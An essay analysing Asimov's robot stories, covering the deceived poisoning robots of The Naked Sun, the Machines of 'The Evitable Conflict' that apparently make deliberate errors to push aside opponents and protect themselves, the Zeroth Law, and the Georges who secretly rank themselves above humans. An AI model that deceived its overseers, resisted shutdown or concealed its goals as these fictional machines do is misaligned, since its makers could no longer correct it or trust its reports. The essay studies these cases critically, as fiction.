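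The added words matter to people who rely on the Law for protection. Someone who knows only the usual wording may assume that any drink a robot brings is safe. Under Baley's wording, the drink's safety depends on whether the robot's information is accurate. A criminal who controls that information can use the robot to harm someone without altering its brain.

"To its knowledge" is also vague, because a robot may suspect harm without being sure of it. Baley assumes that suspicion counts. He says that a robot ordered to put a mysterious liquid in someone's milk and serve it would ask what the liquid was, and might refuse to serve the milk even if told the liquid was safe. This is sensible, but the robot then needs some way to decide how much suspicion is enough to refuse an order.

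Baley's version doesn't require a robot to find out more. Human law often blames people for what they should have known, so a pharmacist who never reads labels can't excuse a fatal mistake by saying he didn't know what was in the bottle. A robot pharmacist could use that excuse. A robot that avoided asking questions would find the First Law easier to keep than a curious robot, because it would know about fewer dangers.

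### How the poisoning works

Baley explains the method to Leebig with an imaginary glass of milk. One robot pours the milk and serves it, and a different robot adds the poison. The criminal speaks only to the robot that adds the poison.

| Step | What the robot knows | Does it break the First Law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The serving robot pours a glass of milk | The milk is ordinary, and someone is going to drink it | No, because milk is harmless |
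| The mixing robot adds a liquid to the glass | The criminal has said that the liquid is harmless, that he only wants to see its effect on milk, and that the mixture will be thrown out | No, because it expects nobody to drink the mixture |
| The mixing robot forgets what it did, as the criminal ordered | It has no reason to think that anyone will need the information | No, because it sees no danger in forgetting |
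| The serving robot gives the milk to a man, who drinks it and dies | As far as it knows, the milk is the same as when it poured it | No, because it doesn't know about the liquid |

The criminal tells the mixing robot two lies, that the liquid is harmless and that the mixture will be thrown out, and orders it to forget. The first lie might not be enough, since Baley thinks a robot could still refuse to serve the liquid. The second is more important. If nobody is going to drink the milk, it hardly matters what the liquid is, and the First Law doesn't apply. The order to forget prevents the robot from warning anyone if it later sees the glass on a dinner table.

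Leebig protests first that this can't happen, then that no man would give such orders. Baley answers that somebody has, because he can see no other way for the poison to have reached Gruer. He is inferring this, since he hasn't found the robot that added the poison or anyone who heard the order. But the inference explains how robots that can't knowingly hurt anyone could serve poison. It also suggests that the criminal must know exactly which words will make a robot hesitate, and Leebig knows robots better than anyone else on the planet.

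### The arrow and the arm

Baley is the target of another attempt, at the farm where Solaria raises its children. A boy named Bik shoots a poisoned arrow at him and misses. Baley concludes that one robot poisoned the arrow without knowing what it was for. Another robot then gave it to Bik and mentioned that the visitor was from Earth.

Solarians think of people from Earth as dirty and diseased, so the remark, which was true, was enough to make the boy shoot. To see the danger, the robot would have needed to know what was on the arrow and understand how a child might react to the remark. Baley's version of the Law therefore depends partly on what a robot knows about people's prejudices.

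Delmarre, by contrast, is killed with a robot's arm. Leebig has been designing robots with detachable limbs, and one of them is in Delmarre's house. Leebig knows that Delmarre and Gladia quarrel, so he instructs the robot to take off an arm and hand it to her when she is in a rage. She hits her husband with it, loses consciousness and afterward remembers nothing. The arm then goes back on the robot, so nobody finds a weapon.

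This part of the solution is less convincing than the milk. The robot that mixes the liquid can't see the danger, but the robot in Delmarre's house is looking at a furious woman when it hands her something heavy. Perhaps it doesn't expect violence because Solarians can hardly bear to stand near each other, let alone touch. Once she raises the arm, the inaction clause requires the robot to stop her, and Baley supposes she struck too quickly for that.

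The First Law does affect this robot, but too late. Its brain fails when it sees Delmarre die. Breakdown is supposed to stop a robot before it can do damage, but this one stops working just after it has helped to kill someone. This helps Leebig, because the only witness can no longer give a proper account of the crime.

### Ships that assume other ships are empty

Leebig has a reason to kill Delmarre, who opposed his work on spaceships with positronic brains. Baley sees that such a ship could fight a war while obeying the Three Laws.

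An ordinary robot at the controls of a warship would know that ships carry people, so it couldn't fire on another ship. But a ship that is itself a robot carries nobody, and Baley thinks it would assume other ships are empty too. Its builders could make it unable to receive messages from enemy ships, so no enemy crew could correct the mistake. It would also need no cabins, food, water or air, leaving room for more armor and weapons. Baley suggests that one such ship could defeat whole fleets of human-crewed ships.

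Fandom's *The Naked Sun*, a page on a fan-written wiki, points out that the Three Laws ought to make it unthinkable for robots to fight wars. Leebig's warship gets around them because it falsely believes its targets have no crews, and its builders never let it correct that belief. The work isn't divided among robots, since the ship both aims the gun and fires it. In "Reason", Cutie aimed an energy beam with great precision even though he didn't believe in Earth, and a warship could presumably aim just as well at crews it didn't believe in.

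Keeping the ship ignorant would be harder than fooling the mixing robot, which has to believe a lie for only a few minutes. The ship would have to believe through a whole war that other ships were empty. If it found bodies in the wreckage after a battle, the First Law would forbid it to fire again, and the discovery might destroy its brain. Its builders would therefore have to limit what it could see as well as what it could hear. A ship that couldn't hear the enemy couldn't accept a surrender, so it might go on attacking people who had stopped fighting.

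Other Solarians are horrified at the thought of robots that can harm human beings. (In a later novel, Solarians build robots that recognize only Solarians as human.)

### Why neither robot stops the crime

The First Law limits what each robot may do, and neither robot in Baley's example does anything wrong. The man dies because one robot adds the liquid to the milk and the other serves it. Either step would be harmless alone, and the First Law doesn't make any robot responsible for checking whether both happen.

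The robots have enough information between them to save him. If they told each other what they had just done, they would know that a man was about to drink a mysterious liquid. They still wouldn't know it was poison, because the criminal had said it was harmless, but by Baley's account they would know enough to make a robot ask questions and perhaps refuse to serve the drink.

Leebig arranges this kind of death deliberately, but it could also happen by chance in any household that divides its work among robots. One robot might thicken a sauce with ground peanuts, and another might serve it to a guest who is allergic to them. If the cook doesn't know about the allergy and the waiter doesn't know about the peanuts, both obey the First Law and the guest may die.

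How serious the problem is depends partly on what counts as one robot. Clarke suggests that some future robots might have a main intelligence in one place and sensors and working parts spread elsewhere. If a single brain controlled both the mixing and the serving, it would be one robot under the First Law, and it would know that the milk it was serving contained the liquid. Leebig would then have to deceive the whole system or make it forget. Solaria's robots have separate brains, so he can deceive one without deceiving the other.

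### Possible repairs

Robots could ask the purpose of every order, but this would help only if they could also judge the answer. The Laws seem to allow such questions, since Clarke notes that a robot would generally be free to seek clarification. In Baley's example, however, the criminal gives the mixing robot a false purpose before it can ask. A robot able to judge that purpose might wonder, for instance, why anyone would test a liquid in a glass that another robot had just poured for dinner.

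The questions would also be a nuisance. If each of a Solarian's 10,000 robots asked just one question a day and each answer took five seconds, the owner would spend almost fourteen hours a day answering. Most people would soon give the same answer to everything, so a lie would no longer stand out.

Robots could instead share what they know. Before serving the milk, the serving robot could ask every other robot on the estate whether anyone had put something in it. Solaria's robots can already contact each other at a distance, so they wouldn't need new equipment. But the mixing robot has forgotten the liquid and would honestly answer no. Sharing would work only if robots kept records that no order could erase. They would then have to disobey some orders, which the Second Law allows only when an order conflicts with the First Law. The order to forget seems harmless to the mixing robot, so that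 exception doesn't apply.

People sometimes have good reasons to tell a robot to forget something, such as a private conversation. On Solaria, where robots do everything for everyone, a permanent shared record would contain nearly everything people did at home, and anyone who could question the robots could read it. Robots can also share mistakes, as they do in "Little Lost Robot".

Looking for dangerous combinations in general would be much harder than asking about one glass. If a central computer compared only the latest action of each robot on an estate of 10,000, it would have to check nearly 50 million pairs, and Leebig could use three robots instead of two.

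The strictest repair is for robots to refuse any task that nobody has explained to them. Clarke writes that a robot may need to recognize foolish or illegal orders and decline them, or at least question them. A robot that refused all unexplained orders would go much further and would often break the Second Law. In an emergency, people might die while the robot waited for a worker to explain why it should close a valve. A criminal could also get around the rule by lying about the purpose of a task.

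The harm done by refusing orders depends on how often robots would refuse and how much trouble each refusal would cause. Suppose one order in ten million is part of a murder, and suspicious robots wrongly refuse one harmless order in a thousand. They would refuse about 10,000 harmless orders for every murderous one. If each mistake delayed somebody by a minute, they would waste about a week in total, which is worth accepting to save a life. But if even a few of the refusals happened in emergencies, they could easily cause more deaths than they prevented.

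A narrower rule seems better than any of these. Robots could refuse to put an unidentified substance into anything drinkable, whatever they were told would happen to the drink. Cooks and nurses would have to label things properly, which they should do anyway, and the criminal in Baley's example would fail at the second step. The rule wouldn't have saved Delmarre, though, because it doesn't cover detachable arms. The makers would have to add a rule for each new method, probably after somebody had used it.

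### Who is to blame?

When Baley describes the poisoned milk, Leebig objects that the murderer would be the man who gave the order. Baley agrees but adds that the robots would still be the instruments of the murder. Both are right. It makes no sense to blame the robots, because they intend no harm and have no reason to expect any. In English and American criminal law, someone who gets an unsuspecting person to deliver poison is guilty of the killing, and the person who delivers it is an "innocent agent".

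Leebig can use only robots that don't understand what they are doing. A human accomplice who knew the plan might go along with it, perhaps for money, and might later confess, but the First Law would force a robot that knew the plan to stop him. The law therefore makes it much harder to use a robot for murder, but anyone who investigates the crime will find only innocent robots, some of which may have forgotten their part in it.

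Gladia is harder to judge. Leebig arranged for her to have a weapon when she was least able to control herself, and Baley regards her as Leebig's unwilling instrument. But she struck her husband in anger, while the serving robot only brings someone a drink. Baley conceals what she did, and she leaves for another planet, Aurora. According to Fandom, he does this partly because of the unfulfilled romance between them, which makes him a doubtful judge of her guilt.

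Leebig's own death shows that a robot's part in a killing reveals little about the human's intent. Baley sends Daneel to arrest Leebig, who doesn't realize that Daneel is a robot and is so frightened of having another person near him that he kills himself before Daneel can take him into custody. Daneel knows that Solarians hate personal contact, but he could hardly have expected a suicide. Like the serving robot in Baley's example, he has carried out a human's instruction and a man has died. The two cases differ in what the human intended, an arrest in Baley's case and a murder in Leebig's, which a law that applies only to robots doesn't cover.

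### The comparison with ordinary tools

A defender of the Three Laws could say that none of this is unique to robots. People poison each other with ordinary cups, and a postal worker may unknowingly deliver a bomb. Nobody blames the cup or concludes that the postal service is useless. Asimov compared the Laws to the handle of a knife, which doesn't prevent murder either.

This is a good defense of building robots. It even suggests that robots are safer than most tools, because a poisoner who uses them needs not only poison but also a plan that keeps the robots from understanding what they are doing. A robot would have refused a direct order from Leebig to poison Gruer, so Clarke's claim that the First Law prevents people from using a robot as an accomplice in murder is true of direct orders.

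But robots also give a murderer opportunities that a cup doesn't. Leebig can poison a man without going near him, which matters on a planet where no Solarian would willingly visit another. He needs expert knowledge to invent the method, but the order in Baley's example is only a few sentences long, and anyone who heard it could repeat it.

People are careful with knives and strange parcels because they know the danger, but Solarians take food and drink from robots all day and trust the First Law to keep them safe. They should at least learn Baley's version of the law, because the usual wording gives them no reason to suspect that a robot might not know what is in the glass it is carrying.

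## "The Evitable Conflict" and "That Thou Art Mindful of Him": who counts as human

Leebig's robots in *The Naked Sun* help kill people because they have the facts wrong. The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (*Astounding*, June 1950) and "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, May 1974) understand their situation very well, and they keep the Three Laws but change whom the Laws protect.

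"The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, Stephen Byerley, whom Susan Calvin suspects of being a robot, is in his second term as World Co-ordinator, the head of the world government. Four enormous positronic computers called the Machines plan the economy, one for each of the world's Regions. The First Law binds them as it binds any other robot. They can't force anyone to follow their plans, but people do because the plans work, and famine and war have disappeared.

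Byerley tells Calvin that Europeans once thought wars between dynasties were inevitable, then wars between Catholics and Protestants, then wars over colonies. Fighting settled none of these disputes, and each faded when economic and social conditions changed. He believes the Machines have ended this cycle, but only as long as they do their job, so a few small mistakes worry him a great deal.

### Five small errors

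| Where | What went wrong | Link to opponents of the Machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Steel | It produced 20,000 long tons too much | Five directors belong to the Society for Humanity |
| The Mexican Canal | It is two months late, after a cave-in | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, is a member |
| The mercury mines at Almaden, Spain | Output has been low since spring | At least one man at the owner, Consolidated Cinnabar, was a member |
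| An iodine plant in the East | It failed after a more efficient plant opened in the same city | Rama Vrasayana, who ran it, is a member |
| A food factory at Tientsin, China | It temporarily laid off a few thousand workers | None that anyone mentions |

The surplus steel would last the world only a few days, and the officials who run the four Regions all tell Byerley not to worry. But the official in Shanghai puts the past year's waste at just under a tenth of one percent of output, and Byerley remembers a figure closer to a thousandth of one percent from the Machines' first years. If both are right, waste has grown almost a hundredfold.

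Byerley looks for the cause by elimination. Vincent Silver, the research director of U.S. Robots, assures him that the Machines correct themselves and can't be faulty. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, says nobody could feed them false data, because a false figure would conflict with the rest of their data. If someone entered 57 degrees Fahrenheit as the average July temperature in Iowa, the Machine would not give an answer.

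That leaves the possibility that people receive correct answers and ignore them. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who dislike taking instructions from the Machines. He plans to outlaw it, remove its members from responsible posts and require applicants for executive and technical jobs to swear that they don't belong. He admits that this would sacrifice some civil liberties.

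Calvin answers that disobeying the Machines has no effect, because a Machine records how far and in which direction each executive departs from its instructions, then adjusts its next instructions to compensate. If it wants 100 tons of steel from a director who always makes 10 percent more than it tells him to, it asks for 91 tons and gets about 100. So if World Steel has produced too much, Calvin concludes, the Machine must have wanted the surplus.

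### Calvin's explanation

Because the Machines work for everybody, Calvin thinks the First Law has changed its meaning for them: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake, and they have been deliberately making small errors to remove their opponents from positions of influence.

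The results fit Calvin's theory. Villafranca has resigned. Vrasayana now works as an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility. Consolidated Cinnabar is selling its mines to a Spanish group, and Calvin expects the World Steel directors to lose control of the industry.

This reading also changes which Law takes priority. A robot's self-preservation normally falls under the Third Law and gives way to any order. But if humanity would suffer without the Machines, the First Law requires them to protect themselves, and an order to shut down would no longer override that. Asimov doesn't show anyone giving such an order.

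Some details support Calvin over Byerley. Villafranca insists that he followed the Machine's figures faithfully and that it gave different ones when his superiors checked. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, dismisses this as the excuse of a man who won't blame himself. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth and the Machine framed him. Vrasayana didn't obviously disobey either, since the Machine approved the competing plant and failed to warn him to modernize.

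But Calvin never accounts for the workers at Tientsin. Food factories across the Eastern Region grow more than two thousand strains of yeast. The Region's Machine has to predict which flavors will become fashionable, and it may have predicted wrong. If so, the Machines make ordinary mistakes, and some of the other errors could be ordinary too.

### How much may one person suffer?

Calvin says a Machine "cannot harm a human being more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number. Vrasayana, for example, still earns a living. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise says that the Machines technically break the First Law, but that the harm they do is very small.

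Calvin doesn't explain where this limit comes from, and adding up harm across humanity would not produce it. Earth has 3.3 billion people in the story. If losing the Machines gave each person one bad day, the total would be about nine million years of misery. Someone who raised the chance of this by one in a million would cause, on average, nine years of misery. A Machine that only compared totals could have him locked up for eight years, because eight is less than nine.

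The Machines may do little harm because the original First Law still protects each individual, or because they use the mildest method that works. If the second explanation is right, Vrasayana suffered little only because losing his factory was enough to make him harmless, and a more determined opponent might have suffered much more. The story doesn't favor either explanation, because the Machines' opponents in it all give way easily.

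The canal incident suggests that the limit is fragile. If the Machine gave Villafranca bad figures, it caused a cave-in to discredit one engineer. Ngoma believes nobody died, but he isn't certain. Unless the Machine could predict exactly where and when the earth would fall, it risked the lives of workers who had nothing to do with the Society.

The Machines also punish people for their opinions without accusing them of anything. Byerley's plan would punish the same people in much the same way, but he would need the support of his Congress, and the people punished would at least know what had happened to them and could object.

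### Why nobody can check the Machines

Silver can't confirm his own claim that the Machines are free of errors. Mathematicians spent several years designing a positronic brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process. The Machines are the product of ten such steps, and no human can inspect them in detail.

Byerley gave one Machine the data on the surplus steel, together with its earlier answer, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought the Machine might be unable to give any answer that implied it could harm someone. Calvin thinks it is withholding an explanation because people would be hurt to learn that they no longer control their future. Herbie withheld an answer for a similar reason. But a Machine concealing a mistake could give the same reply.

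The results don't settle the matter either. Calvin says only the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity. It might be a simple farming life with fewer people, complete urbanization, a caste system or anarchy, and the Machines would lead people there, preferably without telling them. If she is right, hardship isn't evidence against the Machines, because it might be a necessary step toward something better. Similarly, no evidence can count against Cutie's belief in the Master.

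Calvin admits that she is guessing and asks Byerley to trust her lifetime of experience with robots. But earlier that evening, she told him her method was "virtually useless" for the Machines, since they have no personality and leave little room for the Laws to interact.

### Wonderful or horrible?

Byerley calls the situation horrible. "Perhaps how wonderful!" Calvin replies. In her view, people never controlled their future. It always depended on the climate, war and economic forces they didn't understand, whereas the Machines understand these forces and use them for humanity's benefit. The harm so far is that a few powerful men have worse jobs, which most people would probably accept in return for lasting peace. Madame Szegeczowska, who runs the European Region, is happy for Europe to depend economically on the North because peace is pleasant "after seven thousand years of war".

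Asimov later gave this favorable view some support. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a character recalls that the Machines phased themselves out once they had solved the ecological problems that threatened society. Few human rulers with so much power have given it up voluntarily, but the Machines reasoned that people would come to depend on them and be harmed by it.

On the alarmed reading, Calvin's comparison with climate and war is misleading. People can build a dam against a flood, which will not adapt to get around it, and they can vote out a bad government. But the Machines plan for resistance, so even a rebel ends up carrying out their plan. Their retirement is only partly reassuring, because the same rule led them first to preserve themselves and later to retire, and they apparently made both decisions without consulting anyone.

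The disagreement depends largely on whether the Machines know what is good for people, and the story gives reasons to doubt it. Mackenzie says they can't grade cotton. Expert buyers do it by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, but they can't explain what they feel, so there is nothing to enter as data. Ngoma remembers a labor shortage in Mexico caused by a lack of women nearby, which the Machine missed because nobody had thought to give it any information about sex. A planner that can overlook this is unlikely to know whether people would be happier in a caste system. Calvin's trust is reasonable when the Machines decide how much steel to make, since people broadly agree on what a good answer would be, but much less so when the Machines choose what kind of society people should live in.

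### The Zeroth Law

Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation of *The Caves of Steel* contains a similar idea that Asimov didn't write. In the original, the detective Elijah Baley wonders whether a very clever robot might harm a person for the long-term good of humankind. Brécard turns this passing thought into an explicit exception to the First Law, for a robot that can prove that humanity in general would benefit.

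Asimov (1985) finally made the protection of humanity a law in *Robots and Empire*, which has a chapter titled "The Zeroth Law". The law forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm, and its number puts it ahead of the First Law. In the version on Petascale.org, the First Law ends with an exception, "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics". In Calvin's account, the Machines reinterpret the First Law, whereas the later robots keep it but allow the Zeroth Law to override it.

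R. Daneel Olivaw, Baley's robot partner, works out the new law himself, without engineers having built it into his brain. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces it to his memory of the dying Baley, who compared a single life to one thread in a tapestry and urged Daneel to think of the whole. If a robot can reason its way to a law above the First, its makers can't promise that the laws they installed will always take priority.

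Daneel discusses the idea with Giskard, a robot who can read and alter minds. They discover a plot against Earth, which EBSCO says leads to a race to prevent a nuclear disaster. Giskard prevents only the fastest version of the disaster. He lets one of the conspirators make Earth's crust radioactive gradually, because he thinks this will push people to leave the planet and settle the Galaxy, which would be better for humanity in the long run.

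The decision destroys Giskard. He knows that the people of Earth will lose their home, but he can only estimate the benefit, which lies centuries away. Herbie broke down because all his choices harmed someone. Giskard has a rule that permits his choice, but he can't be sure he has applied it correctly, and that uncertainty is enough to ruin his brain. Before it fails, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

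In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, Daneel admits that the Zeroth Law never worked properly. A robot can estimate an injury to a person, because a person is "a concrete object", but "Humanity is an abstraction", so in practice the robots could never decide what would injure it.

Better forecasts would reduce the difficulty but not remove it. Suppose a policy makes most people slightly richer but ruins a small minority, or produces a smaller population that is happier on average. A robot could know every consequence for every individual and still not know whether humanity had come to harm, because the law doesn't define how to combine those consequences.

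Daneel's remedy is to encourage a project to join all life in the Galaxy into one shared mind, which would give the law a single being to protect. People would have to become something quite different so that robots could apply a rule meant to serve them.

### Which people should a robot obey?

The ordinary Three Laws don't distinguish between people. In "Feminine Intuition" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, October 1969), which Asimov included in *The Complete Robot*, Calvin uses this to solve a mystery. A robopsychologist has died after reporting that someone else heard a robot give an important answer. His colleagues look for a scientist, but Calvin realizes that the witness was a truck driver. She reasons that to a robot "all men are truly equal", and that the dead man had learned to think the same way.

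If a robot must treat all humans equally, it must obey anyone who gives it an order, including people who mean it harm. Early in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), two young men meet the robot Andrew Martin on a country road. They order him to undress and stand on his head, and then discuss telling him to take himself apart. Under the Second Law, he cannot refuse. He escapes because a member of the family that once owned him arrives and scares the men off.

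In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", U.S. Robots has never persuaded people to accept robots on Earth, and the colonists on the Moon will soon have no use for them either. Robots in space work mostly with experts, but on Earth they would also get orders from children, criminals and well-meaning people who don't understand the consequences. Keith Harriman, the company's research director, wants to solve this problem with his new JG robots, or Georges, which start by obeying everyone and gradually learn to judge people by qualities such as age, intelligence, maturity and social responsibility.

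The same judgments affect the First Law when every choice will hurt somebody. An ordinary robot that must choose between harming one talented young artist and harming five elderly people spares the five, because it considers only how many people would be hurt. A George would also consider what kind of people they were, if it had time.

Opponents object that a robot has no right to rank human beings. Harriman has no answer and secretly asks his latest model, George Ten, for one. George Ten suggests making small, cheap robots in the shape of animals, with duties so narrow and harmless that the robots wouldn't need the Three Laws. Harriman demonstrates a five-inch bird that catches only fruit flies, and the government is delighted. Harriman expects people to get used to robot birds and bees, and eventually to accept robots that look human. He puts George Ten and the slightly older George Nine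 into storage with just enough power to whisper to each other.

### How the Georges become human

Their conversation takes a month. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Second Law tells a robot to obey human beings. When orders conflict, it has to decide whom to obey, or whether to obey at all.
2. To decide this, it must define "human being".
3. Shape, size and composition are no help, because two people who look alike may differ in intelligence, education, maturity and responsibility.
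4. So the "human being" it must obey is someone fit to give the order "by mind, character, and knowledge", and the fittest person takes priority.
5. The First Law protects all human beings, but if someone has to be hurt, the fittest should suffer least.
6. Of all the reasoning individuals they have met, regardless of shape, each George considers the other the fittest.
7. Their brains can distinguish metal from flesh, but their need to disregard shape is stronger.
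8. They are therefore human beings under the Three Laws, and more important ones than the people who built them.

The Georges conclude that robots like themselves must eventually dominate. Ordinary people will still have some protection, but not when it conflicts with protecting or obeying robots like the Georges. George Ten proposed the animal robots with this future in mind.

A designer could have objected at step 4. Harriman asks which humans a robot should obey, and the Georges answer by redefining who is human. These are separate questions. A six-year-old isn't fit to give orders in a power station, but she is still human, and a robot should pull her away from the machinery.

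Harriman could have made the robots check that someone belongs to the human species before judging their fitness. Suppose an engineer scores 8 for fitness, a child 3 and George Ten 9. A robot that ranks only members of the species would obey the engineer, but the Georges rank all reasoning individuals together, so George Ten comes first. Step 7 shows that they already have the information they need to exclude themselves, but their designers gave it less weight than the instruction to ignore appearances.

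That instruction made sense because people have often used appearance as an excuse to treat others as less than human. A test for flesh would also cause trouble in Asimov's stories set further in the future. By the time of *Robots and Empire*, Gladia, from *The Naked Sun*, has an artificial thumb, an artificial hip socket and some rewired nerves. But she was born human, so a rule based on birth would include her while excluding the Georges.

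The Georges try to check their reasoning. George Ten knows that he tends to favor an idea because he thought of it, so he asks George Nine for an outside opinion. But George Nine is a slightly simpler version of the same design, so when he agrees, he is probably repeating the same mistake. George Nine has also met very few people to compare George Ten with, and George Ten may not deserve such a high mark for character, since he is steering his makers toward a plan he hides from them. A skeptical human could have raised all these points, but Harriman had forbidden George Ten to discuss the project with any other human.

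Andrew Martin also wants to count as human, but he pursues this openly. He asks a court for his freedom, campaigns for laws to protect robots, and finally persuades the world's government to declare him a man after arranging for his own brain to die. People could have refused him at any of these steps, but they have no chance to refuse the Georges because nobody knows what the Georges have decided.

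Asimov spent much of his career opposing stories about dangerous robots. Yet he described "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" as "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story", but noted that it kept strictly to the Three Laws. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews dislikes its vaguely anti-robot feeling but says Asimov never explored the redefinition of "human being" more carefully.

### Humans by accent

The Georges work out their definition of a human for themselves. In *Robots and Empire*, the people of Solaria deliberately teach their robots a false one, that only someone who speaks with a Solarian accent is human. The robots can then kill any visitor from another world without breaking the First Law.

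Fandom's *Robots and Empire* describes a spaceship captain called D.G. who lands on Solaria with Gladia and a robot, Daneel. The overseer of an estate, a robot called Landaree who looks like a woman, attacks D.G. as soon as he tries to question her. She refuses to accept D.G. or Daneel as human. She does accept Gladia, who was born on Solaria, but this isn't enough to override her instructions to destroy intruders.

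An accent is a poor test even for the Solarians' own purposes, because a foreign spy could learn it and a Solarian who couldn't speak would fail. It is also more dangerous than the rule for Leebig's warships, which believe that other ships are empty but could be corrected by the sight of a crew. Landaree can see that D.G. is alive and hear him talk, but his accent confirms her belief that he isn't human.

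### Widening the First Law or replacing the people it protects

In "The Evitable Conflict," the Machines extend the First Law to humanity as a whole, probably including people not yet born. Everyone it already protected still counts, even members of the Society for Humanity, but each person now counts for less relative to the whole. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him," the Georges give robots like themselves priority over ordinary people under the Law.

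Suppose a fire threatens five people and one George, and a robot can save only the five or the George. Under the Machines' rule, the robot would normally save the five, since a single robot matters to humanity only if many people depend on it. Under the Georges' rule, it would save the George. Harriman said that even the most valuable robot must destroy itself for "the most useless human being" and that nobody could tamper with this, but the Georges reverse that priority while leaving the wording of the Laws unchanged.

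The Georges' change is clearly worse for the people affected. The Machines took away Vrasayana's factory but left him with a job, and they had a reason he might have accepted if anyone had told him. The Georges would have no reason to look after him whenever his interests conflicted with theirs.

But the Georges' mistake is easier to prevent. A designer can set the definition of "human being" before asking a robot to rank anyone, and can test whether the robot applies it. Such a definition would not restrain the Machines, because they already count Vrasayana as human. They decide for him how much his factory matters compared with everyone else's future, and neither he nor Byerley can check their answer.

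## Whether the stories show the Laws failing or working

"That Thou Art Mindful of Him" ends with the two Georges in storage and their makers unaware of what the robots have decided. The Georges haven't broken any of the Three Laws, but U.S. Robots would hardly say its safeguards had worked. Several of the main cases are similarly hard to judge, because a robot can keep the Laws and still do something nobody wanted.

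| Story | What went wrong | Did a human order or alteration cause it? | Who suffered | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Runaround" | Speedy circled the pool instead of fetching selenium | Yes, a casual order and a strengthened Third Law | Speedy limped, and two men nearly died | Powell risked his life to trigger the First Law |
| "Liar!" | Herbie told comforting lies | No, an unexplained accident in manufacture let him read minds | Calvin, Bogert and Herbie himself | Calvin drove Herbie to a breakdown |
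| "Little Lost Robot" | Nestor 10 hid, then attacked Calvin | Yes, a shortened First Law and an angry order | Calvin, whom it pushed to the ground | A test exposed it, and gamma rays destroyed it |
| "Reason" | Cutie stopped believing in Earth and took over the station | No | Nobody | Powell left him in charge |
| "Evidence" | Nobody could tell whether the mayor was a robot | Perhaps, if John secretly built him | The heckler, if he was human | Nobody ever found out |
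| *The Naked Sun* | Robots supplied poison and a weapon without knowing it | Yes, Leebig's orders and lies | Delmarre and Leebig died, and Gruer collapsed | Baley exposed Leebig |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | The Machines apparently made errors on purpose | No | Several executives, and perhaps some workers | Calvin urged Byerley to trust the Machines |
| "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" | The Georges counted themselves as the most important humans | Partly, an instruction to judge people by their fitness | Nobody yet | Nobody found out |

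Human orders or alterations clearly contributed to four of the eight cases. A defender of the Laws can blame the people involved, as Calvin tends to do, but a safeguard for a machine that takes orders has to cope with the careless, angry and dishonest orders people give every day. Blaming people is a stronger defense when somebody has changed the Laws themselves, which happened only to Speedy and Nestor 10.

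The stories contain less harm than the list of mishaps suggests. As far as anyone knows, only Delmarre and Leebig die. No robot with the complete First Law knowingly causes a bodily injury, with two possible exceptions. Byerley may have been a robot that hit a real man, and the Machine may have expected its false figures to make the canal collapse on somebody.

The Laws do much worse at keeping robots under control. In six of the eight cases, robots disobey people, hide from them or quietly work around them, though nobody is known to die in those cases. Both deaths occur in *The Naked Sun*, where the robots do what humans tell them.

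The Laws therefore work fairly well in the stories if they are meant only to stop robots from attacking people, but they fail in many ways if robots are also expected to carry out instructions or leave important decisions to people.

### Asimov's defense and Gunn's variations

Asimov never claimed the Laws had no gaps. He was grateful for their ambiguity because it gave him plots, and in 1964 he promised only that engineers would make robots as safe as they could. In his view, the mishaps in the stories are to be expected even with a good safeguard when conditions are difficult.

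The way the robots go wrong gives some support to the view that the Laws work. They circle, lie, hide, freeze or take over a control room, but they very rarely turn violent. Engineers often try to make systems fail safely in this way. A railway signal that loses power, for example, should show red, which delays trains rather than risking a collision. The robots' misbehavior also follows from the Laws, so Powell and Calvin can work out what a robot is doing and why.

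The critic James Gunn was more interested in how the stories work as fiction. His 1982 study of Asimov read them as variations on the ambiguity of the Three Laws. This explains why the Laws cause trouble so regularly but always survive it. Asimov needed a new difficulty for each story, and he needed the Laws intact for the next one. Gunn's reading is compatible with either the view that the Laws fail or the view that they work, because a premise can suit a series of stories whether or not it would make a good safety standard.

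### Clarke's verdict

Clarke draws a much stronger conclusion, that the stories taken together disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. He builds up to this in several steps:

1. The Laws leave many cases open. Suppose a man threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts somebody else. The First Law forbids the robot to hurt the other person and also forbids it to let the man die.
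2. The robot must therefore use judgment, and its judgment depends on probabilities that it can only estimate.
3. A robot can also do harm through ignorance. One without first-aid training might move an accident victim and injure the person's spine. In "Lenny" (*Infinity Science Fiction*, January 1958), a robot with very little understanding breaks a man's arm while fending off a pretend attack, because it doesn't know that the bone will break.
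4. The three written Laws don't fully explain how Asimov's robots behave, so the robots must be following unwritten ones too.
5. Writing those down produces a longer and more complicated list, which makes the original problems worse and adds new ones. Some of the weaknesses are therefore probably inherent in any set of laws.

To support the fourth step, Clarke drafts some of the missing laws. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws govern its actions. Another requires it to perform the duties its makers programmed into it, and a third forbids it to help build a robot without the Laws. He thinks robots would also need rules about whom to obey and protect when some robots supervise others. He concedes that even this longer set wouldn't always produce the right behavior.

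### What invented cases can prove

An invented case can show that a rule has a gap. Readers can check the wording of the First Law and see that it doesn't define harm or specify how a robot should respond to a man who threatens suicide.

But some cases depend on facts that Asimov made up. Speedy circles the pool because opposing potentials balance in his brain, and a robot without such potentials might have gone to the pool. Nestor 10 pushes Calvin down because the shortened Law has apparently made its brain unstable, which nobody could have learned from the Law's wording. These plots are weak evidence about any other machine. The poisoned milk in *The Naked Sun* is much stronger evidence, because it requires only two robots, neither of which knows what the other has done.

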